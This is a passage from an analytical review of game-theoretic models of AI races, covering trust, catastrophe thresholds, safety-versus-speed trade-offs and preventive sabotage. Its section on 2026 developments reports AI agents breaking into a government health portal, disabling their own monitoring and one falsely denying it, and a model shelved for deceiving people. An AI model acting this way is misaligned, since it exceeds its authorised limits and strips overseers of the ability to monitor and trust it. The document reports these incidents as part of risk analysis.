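Whether racing is a problem of trust also depends on what states want. A state that wants only safety gains little by racing alone. One that wants to dominate may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Supporters of racing generally present their aims as defensive, but Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority", which a Chinese planner has no reason to regard as purely defensive.

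Katzke and Futerman place their hopes in verification because no realistic promise can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman arguing that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance usually also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect ASI to be an easier case because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep it separate from the rest of the economy.

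This looked more convincing in 2024 than it does now. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Much of their recent progress has also come from better algorithms, which Katzke and Futerman themselves warn could make ASI projects smaller and harder to detect. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. A state might therefore see every data centre its rival owns and still not know how close the rival is to ASI.

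States may not need to rely on verification alone, because a state that can withstand a surprise has less to lose by trusting its rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests combining mutual restraint and assurance with resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### How bad losing control would have to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post, answers two arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks any arms control agreement would be unstable because a state could too easily break out of it and start an intelligence explosion. Hunter Ash, who rejects the case for AI safety, argues that a state can build a nuclear bomb without using it, but if safety advocates are right, building artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the same act as "firing" it. A state that abstains would therefore have nothing to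 retaliate with. Ash concludes that fear of catastrophe can restrain states only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

In the post's game, neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds ASI. If someone builds it and keeps control, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. The winning side loses control with probability *q*, and both sides then lose *k*. A state that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*) − *qk*, which is negative if

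*q* > 1/(1 + *k*)

Above this threshold, the game is a trust dilemma. Ash's threshold of 50% is correct only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

The post stresses that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. That is true because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint does not worry about losing. But if a state is unsure, the more it fears losing, the more trust it needs. If the risk of losing control is 20%, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure of its rival's restraint. If losing the race were three times as bad as winning is good, the state would have to be 62% sure. If the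 risk were 11%, just above the threshold, it would have to be 90% sure even with the original payoffs. Ash's worry is therefore a reason why trust may fail, but it does not prove that states face a prisoner's dilemma.

A reader's comment under the post questions whether catastrophe is so much worse than winning is good. Winning could mean using the resources of the whole universe or, for an individual leader, living for centuries. Someone who thinks this way might put *k* near 1 and hold back only if the risk of catastrophe reached 50%. The post's author replies that most decision-makers in government do not consider longer lives, though the heads of AI companies might.

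### Four regions

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, to determine when a moratorium on ASI would serve each state's own interests. The answer depends on four quantities.

- Δ is the leader's capability gap over the trailing state, which combines such things as computing power, research progress and economic output.
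- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so with *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, in units of what a safe win is worth.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The lower it is, the more surely the more capable state wins.

A state that races gains speed equal to 0.15 on the capability scale, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

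With equal rivals, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the model gives these chances.

| | State wins safely | Rival wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only the state races | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Only the rival races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to a state's chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice unless *C*, the badness of catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, is above 1.59. If the rival races, racing too adds about 24.3 points to the chance of a safe win and only 2.7 points to the chance of catastrophe, because the rival's racing already creates most of the danger. In that case, a state pauses only if *C* is above 8.86, the ratio of the two increases before rounding.

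For equal rivals, this creates three regions of *C*. Below 1.59, the only stable outcome is for both to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption", though it involves no attack. Between 1.59 and 8.86, both racing and both pausing are stable, and which occurs depends on trust. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony". As *C* rises through the middle region, a state needs steadily less trust to pause. By these formulas, it should pause at *C* = 3 if it is at least 48% sure that its rival will pause, and at *C* = 5 if it is at least 20% sure.

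The fourth region, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. With a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both race or both pause. Racing could add very little to that chance and would put 15% of its wins at risk, so the leader pauses even if its rival races. The trailing state has a 5% chance of winning if both pause, but 18% if it races while the leader pauses. Racing raises its chance of a safe win by 10.8 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7. It therefore races unless *C* is above 3.93, in which case both pause.

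In symbols, let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both choose the same strategy, which is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) for the leader and the remainder for the trailing state. The state joins a rival in pausing if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − *P*) − 1

and pauses next to a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

States are less likely to show restraint when one has a small lead than when neither leads. With a gap of 0.1, both states race until *C* reaches about 2.8, compared with 1.59 for equal rivals, because the trailing state has more to gain from cutting corners and the leader will not pause while it does. Export controls that widen an American lead would therefore reduce what the United States would lose by pausing but give China more reason to race.

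Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less. With *W* at 0.7, the two thresholds for equal rivals fall to 0.81 and about 5.9. They also fall, to 0.76 and 2.16, if σ doubles to 0.2. A higher σ means that luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner, so a state gains less by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins.

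The model also uses a single number for both the risk of racing and the speed gained from it. If that number were 30% instead of 15%, the lower threshold would drop to 0.58 but the upper one would rise to about 21. A state in the model could not learn that racing was more dangerous without also concluding that it was faster, although in reality a race might be dangerous without being much faster.

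*C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than domination by the rival, because a safe defeat counts as zero when *W* = 1. The states in *The Manhattan Trap* regard the two as equally bad, so their *C* is zero. In this model they would race if they were evenly matched, although Katzke and Futerman argue that they should hold back.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that neither state builds ASI, so neither dominates the other. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes ASI safe, but one state still wins. A state that fears its rival more than it fears AI could therefore accept a lasting ban but reject a pause that ends in one side's victory.

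### Holding back without an agreement

A state has a selfish reason to pause alone only if pausing makes the world safer or if the state is far enough ahead. In RAND's model and in the August post, one racing state creates the full risk and a second adds nothing to it, so a state that pauses while its rival races only helps the rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

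*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A state's payoff is 3.2 if it advances alone, 2.5 if neither advances, 1.0 if both do and 0.6 if only its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma despite the high risk, because the example makes strategic control four times as valuable as surviving without it.

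Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to control and survival, and the game depends heavily on them. If control is still worth 4, raising the value of survival from 1 to a value between 3 and 8 produces a game of chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Each state most wants to advance alone but would rather give way than join a race. Above 8, each holds back whatever the other does. With control at 4, no value of survival gives a trust dilemma. In a game of chicken, a government gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, so boasts about winning the race might be meant to make the other side give way.

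A leader may also be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's simulation, a trailing state starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader pauses, those ideas gradually run out, and the trailing state takes 12 months to catch up. On these figures, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is too strict by six months. If the trailing state had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the rule would be too generous.

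In this simulation, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both sides pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%, so the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year agreement by pausing alone. An agreement matters much more for longer pauses. If both sides pause for two years, the risk falls to 7%, but a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

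The simulation takes its 18-month race and high level of risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured either. It also assumes that the first state to finish makes the other state's AI harmless. If both programmes instead stay dangerous until each is complete, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79%.

A longer pause needs monitoring, which gets harder with time. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough at first to deter a secret programme. But computing power doubles every six months, so a state that cheated after two years of restraint would need only 5.7 months to catch up, instead of 12. After 18.9 months in the main example, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

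*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race hard even when going fast is not clearly in their own selfish interest. Unilateral restraint is therefore not necessarily naive just because many companies and officials say they are racing. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race with China. A safety measure that slows development only slightly makes sense in all of these games, since it lowers the risk without giving a rival much chance to get ahead.

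### Assumptions the games share

All the models of states treat a country as one player with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what companies do, but American companies chose the goal of building ASI themselves. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US president also plays a domestic game with an election every four years, which rewards short-term decisions. A government could therefore race even if the country as a whole would be better off pausing.

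Companies can also be drawn into a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Below a critical number of firms, each can expect to gain from reaching AGI, but above that number they race even though reaching it has a negative expected value. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they also put more of it into speed and less into safety. Two governments that wanted restraint would first have to impose it on these competing companies.

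More states would also make trust harder. In the RAND example with a cost of 20, a country had to be 80% sure of its rival's restraint. Suppose it must be equally sure that no rival will accelerate, and that it independently gives each rival a 90% chance of holding back. With two rivals, the chance that both hold back is 81%, just above the threshold. With three, the chance that all hold back is 73%, so the country should accelerate. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect restraint to make sense in fewer circumstances when there are more players.

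The right choice for a state may change over time, which a model with a single decision can't show. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a state would pause until it gained more from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. Two states could therefore start in a trust dilemma and end up racing, even if neither cheated or changed its view of the danger.

The models also assume that both states see the risk in the same way, and restraint depends on this more than on anything else. Suppose two equal rivals face the chances in the table above, but one puts *C* at 10 and the other at 1. The worried state pauses and the unworried one races, whatever the other does. The result is Subversion, even though the two are equally capable. The unworried state then wins 82% of the time, and because it wins by racing, the overall chance of catastrophe is 12.3%.

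Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence shows that people are worried, but not that governments fear losing control more than losing the race.

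By late 2026, perceptions of AI's dangers seem to have diverged. *Qiushi* has published a warning that AI could threaten human survival, while Trump has called such warnings a hoax. A leader who sees no risk in acceleration is in RAND's prisoner's dilemma if being first has any advantage, however great the real danger is.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss ASI as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. A government that dismisses ASI will not fear losing control of it, but will also see little to gain from it. Restraint is least likely when a government believes in the gains but not the danger, and Trump's public statements in 2026 come close to this position.

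## How racing raises the risk of losing control of AI

In many game-theoretic models of AI races, the risk of losing control is a fixed number, such as the 15% that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing. In others, it depends on how much safety the racers choose to give up for speed and how early they choose to put a powerful system to use.

A state that wins the race to ASI gains nothing if it loses control of the system. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with ASI could replace anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but that an ASI that escaped control might take the top place itself. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a government turns ASI on its enemies but still controls it. It also excludes accidents that engineers can end by switching the system off.

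### The risk from AI and the risk from racing

Building ASI would carry some risk of losing control even if only one developer worked on it, without time pressure. If that risk were 5% and a race raised it to 10%, ending the race would halve it. If the figures were 90% and 95%, the race would still add five percentage points, but ending it would leave a 90% risk, and the only safe choice would be not to build ASI.

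Developers in a race may spend less on safety, skip tests, or learn less between generations of AI. A race also means more attempts. If two programmes each carry an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is 19%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the risk comes from competition. In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. They divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later system less dangerous. If the companies race, this development takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69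 months and the risk is 6%. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the risk is 47%.

Gan again takes the 18 months and the level of risk from the AI Futures Project's example, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at that speed. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why they might go that fast. The companies have two motives, each of which makes the other worse. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Without the contest for the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. With the contest, but with each company counting all the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%.

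In this model, going slowly helps only because safety research progresses in the meantime. If the companies learned nothing from that research, extra months would prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The share of the risk that comes from racing therefore depends on how quickly people can learn to control AI, which nobody knows.

### Trading safety for speed

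In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model that many later ones draw on. Each of the *n* teams in the model has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

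A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so all the risk in this model comes from competition.

The size of μ shows how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.5, that is enough to beat any fully careful rival, but if μ is 4, a weak team usually cannot catch a strong one this way.

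Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and its AI is now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50%. Halving the enmity removes it entirely, while having five teams raises it to 80%.

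If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. The most capable team still wins, so the first AI is very risky only if every team is weak.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team's choice of safety depends on its advantage over the second team, Δ. It chooses safety Δ/*e*, again up to 1, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The danger is then greatest when the top two teams have similar capabilities, whether high or low. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

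| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Surprisingly, information tends to make the race more dangerous, and complete ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, because two strong teams who know they are level will both cut corners on safety. Public knowledge can be safer when skill matters less and enmity is moderate, as the third row shows.

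Risk usually rises with the number of teams. In Gan's model, it is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

In 2013 it was realistic to assume that teams did not know their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. As of late 2026, developers publish test scores within days of a release, so the useful comparison for states today is between private and public knowledge of capability.

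### When it is safer to know a rival's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states competing for a powerful military technology, and a state whose score is ahead wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, which hardly repays the danger. If *m* is 10, it rises to 73%.

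For two states that know they are equally capable, the model implies a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero at *m* = 2, 56% at *m* = 5 and 78% at *m* = 10.

Luck also changes how information affects risk. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In an indecisive race, close states have little to gain from dropping precautions, so openness is safer on balance. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

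Under the model, a race should become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily, and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the war with Germany would also explain the change.

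In another of their cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles in 1957. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information could have prevented this race. The case shows how a false belief that one is behind can speed up an arms build-up. It is weak evidence about safety, though, because the Americans were building more missiles but not obviously more dangerous ones.

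*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that the leader in AI pulls steadily further ahead. If that is right, these models imply that the two states are most tempted to cut corners before this happens, while they are a few months apart and each believes that a little more speed will decide the outcome. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

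In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are also dangerous, both states take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. This version fits AI better, because a trailing programme would keep training powerful systems of its own. A state that minds disaster less also makes its rival less careful. For example, a democracy that would be careful against another democracy takes more risks against a less careful autocracy.

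### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter

Safety levels are one part of the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, concerns the moment at which a state decides to deploy AGI. The value of AGI, *V*, changes over time. The first state to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI stays under control, and the first state gets most of its value while the second gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π it does not, and each state loses *D*. The payoffs are

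Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state that expects its rival to deploy compares these two lines. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both and cancels. Going first is therefore better than going second as soon as

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

A state with no rival would compare deployment with doing nothing, which is worth zero. It would deploy only if

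*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the region between the two thresholds the "suicide region". There, a state deploys AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. The table uses *I* = 10, *S* = 0.1 and π = 0.5.

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first beats going second above | 25 | 25 |
| Deployment is worth its risk above | 133 | 244 |
| Width of the region | 108 | 219 |

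If *V* is 60 and *D* is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −33 and the follower's is −47. If *D* is 200, the payoffs are −83 and −97. Going first is better by 14 in both cases, so doubling the size of the catastrophe does not change who wants to go first. It only makes the region larger. In the paper's formula for a nuclear first strike, by contrast, a larger *D* is a stronger deterrent.

The paper's algebra has two slips. It gives the width as the first threshold minus the second, which would be negative and would shrink as *D* grows. Taken the right way round, the width grows by (1 − π)/((1 − *S*)π) for each unit of *D*, or about 1.11 here. The condition printed for the region to exist also contains *V*, which should drop out. The correct condition is

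*D* > *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π))

In the example, a catastrophe costing more than 2.5 is enough. Neither slip affects the main argument.

Better safety research shrinks the region. If *D* is 100 and π rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to about 14 and 25, and the width falls from 108 to 11. States would still deploy too early, and they would start doing so at a lower value of *V*, because an AGI that probably works is more worth seizing.

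Even a state that waited until deployment was worth the risk to itself would deploy too soon for the two states together, because it would ignore its rival's loss. Counting both losses puts the threshold at 220 when *D* is 100. Tan suggests charging whoever deploys an unsafe AGI, or guaranteeing the second state a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45% would raise the first threshold from 25 to 220. But it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing these rules on a superpower without international coordination.

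Tan also argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would probably not stop the race, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. That seems incomplete, because a serious accident would also suggest that AI is harder to control. This would lower estimates of π, which does not cancel. If states lowered their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, the value at which they start to deploy would double from 25 to 50.

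### When each side thinks it is safer

The catastrophe cancels only if a state believes that it and its rival are equally likely to keep control. If it trusts its own precautions more, it has another reason to hurry. With *S* = 0, the advantage of going first becomes

π(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the amount of harm the state thinks it would prevent by keeping its rival from deploying first. If *I* is 10 and both chances of success are 50%, a state starts to deploy when *V* reaches 20. If it thinks its rival's chance is 40% and *D* is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, and the threshold falls to zero. If *D* is 200, the state would deploy an AGI even if its value were negative, to stop its rival from deploying one.

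People who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Both sides can believe they are the more trustworthy, although at most one can be right. Tan interprets the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who all run AI companies, as versions of this argument for racing. Amodei's view that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies avoid follows the same reasoning.

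The premium also gives a state a selfish reason to help its rival with safety. In the example with *D* = 100, raising the rival's chance of keeping control from 40% to 50% would raise the state's own threshold from zero back to 20. The state could share safety methods without any agreement, but the rival would have to use them and the state would have to believe that it did. If the methods also made the rival's AI more capable, that could cancel the benefit.

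### If the rival might wait

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Suppose instead that, if the state waits, there is a probability *q* that neither ever deploys. With *V* = 60 and *D* = 100, waiting is worth −47(1 − *q*) and deploying is worth −33, so waiting is better if *q* is above about 30%. With *D* = 200, the threshold falls to about 14%, so a bigger catastrophe does deter deployment when the rival may hold back.

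This explains the apparent conflict with Abraham and colleagues at RAND, who find that mutual restraint is stable if acceleration would do enough shared harm. In both models, a state races if its rival is certain to, however bad the catastrophe would be. But countries in the RAND model choose before either has accelerated, whereas Tan's model starts with the race already under way. Which situation a real government is in depends on what it believes about its rival, and calculating the danger cannot settle that.

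A growing *V* makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If both states expected *V* to stay at 60, neither would have a reason to deploy while the other held back. But if they expect it to pass 133, each knows that the other will want to deploy at that point. Each would rather deploy just before then than come second, so each keeps moving its date ahead of the other's until both are ready to deploy when *V* reaches 25. At that point each can expect to lose about 49, whereas they would lose nothing if neither ever deployed.

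The same kind of backward reasoning can lead to restraint if the players choose when to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each step raises a company's own profits but may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company whose rival has stopped continues only while the percentage gain in profit is larger than the chance of disaster. It would take a step that adds 3% to all its future profits at a 2% risk, but not at a 4% risk. If each company sees the other's decisions immediately, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped at the same level. Each can stop there, knowing that the other will see it and stop as well.

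When companies take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each thinks the other may be a fanatic who never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, while moderate trust makes both immediate stopping and endless racing possible. At that moderate level, faster detection can even do harm, because a company may prefer to see its rival stop before stopping itself.

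*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and start again. Disaster is possible whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, and a pause does not remove the danger until safety research catches up. Low risk leads to racing, and high enough risk rules out endless racing. In between, the companies may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what they expect of each other. Suppose two equally advanced companies could increase their profits by 40% a year by racing, or by 20% a year by keeping pace with safety research. Both would do better at the slower speed if racing brought a yearly disaster rate above 20%. That threshold is very high, but it reflects only the companies' own lost profits, and it would be lower if they also cared about everyone else.

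Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is consistent with the earlier finding that public knowledge can be dangerous, since the two models differ in what teams can observe and when they can act. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn who is ahead and then choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see whether a rival is still racing and react. A government that wants restraint would do best to reveal that it has slowed down, but not necessarily how capable its AI is. In practice, it may be hard to prove the slowdown without revealing those capabilities.

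### How people behave in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

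Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The state of the race mattered more. Players took more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. In the fullest statistical models, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by more than 80%.

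The result conflicts with Tan's model in one respect, though it looks like support for it. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, which in Tan's model should deter risk-taking, yet these players seem to have given the danger too little weight. The findings about falling behind came from exploratory analysis, after the experiment had failed to confirm its main hypotheses. Governments also have advisers and more time than the players had, and they would face a catastrophe instead of a smaller payment. Still, the experiment supports one idea in the models, that a racer's precautions depend on its position and on what its rival has just done.

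### What developers did in 2026

The public statements of AI executives suggest a lack of trust more than a simple wish to win. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that too, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. After Amodei called in September for companies to slow down, Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support, though executives risk little by supporting a joint slowdown when nobody expects one soon. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the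 leading companies from competition.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. But the companies also raise the share they use to make AI more capable from 50% to the maximum of 75%, which speeds up the race and offsets part of the reduction in risk.

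OpenAI went further and dropped the planned October release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI does what its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

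This is evidence against the crudest picture of a race, in which every developer drops its precautions as soon as a rival gets close. It is weaker evidence against the models of racing. A deceptive AI model is a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Shelving a release also does not stop research on the next model, and in Gan's account faster research raises the risk. A short delay may have done little to weaken OpenAI's position. With the strength of competition that Gan assumes, a month's head start improves a company's odds against an otherwise equal rival by only about 8%. In a contest between states for military dominance, a month could matter far more.

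By mid-October, OpenAI had also disclosed 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor them. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

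These incidents fall well short of loss of control because people could still correct or stop the agents, but they show that a leading developer cannot yet rely on its agents to stay within their limits. It is unclear whether competition caused the failures, since a company with no rivals might have had the same trouble. To measure the effect of racing, researchers would need data on how a developer's tests and release decisions change when a rival gets closer, which companies rarely publish.

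The incidents are also a small test of the claim that warning shots change nothing. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. A company that had become less confident of keeping control would behave this way, though regulators and customers can punish a company in ways that nobody can punish a superpower.

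## Attack or sabotage by the state that is falling behind

A state that is losing the race can take more risks with its own AI or try to stop the leader by force. The war between superpowers in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* rests on the old idea in the study of war that a declining state may fight early because it expects to be weaker later.

### Prevention, pre-emption and sabotage

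Karl Mueller of RAND notes in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war, which answers an imminent threat, may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

ASI would blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. If the leading state could turn ASI into dominance within weeks, rivals might see its last months of research as an imminent threat even if it had no plans to attack anyone. In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to keep a rival from acquiring dangerous AI, which Mueller would call preventive.

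Mueller's idea of a preventive attack includes cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and threats as well as missile strikes, and the targets could be power stations, models or researchers as well as data centres. A government choosing among these methods would have to consider how outrageous each would seem and how easily the victim could identify the attacker. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a corrupted training run might pass for an engineering failure. Threats of retaliation do little to deter a government that expects to stay hidden, though an attack small enough to hide will probably achieve less. The leading state could also use these methods to keep its rivals behind.

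### The commitment problem

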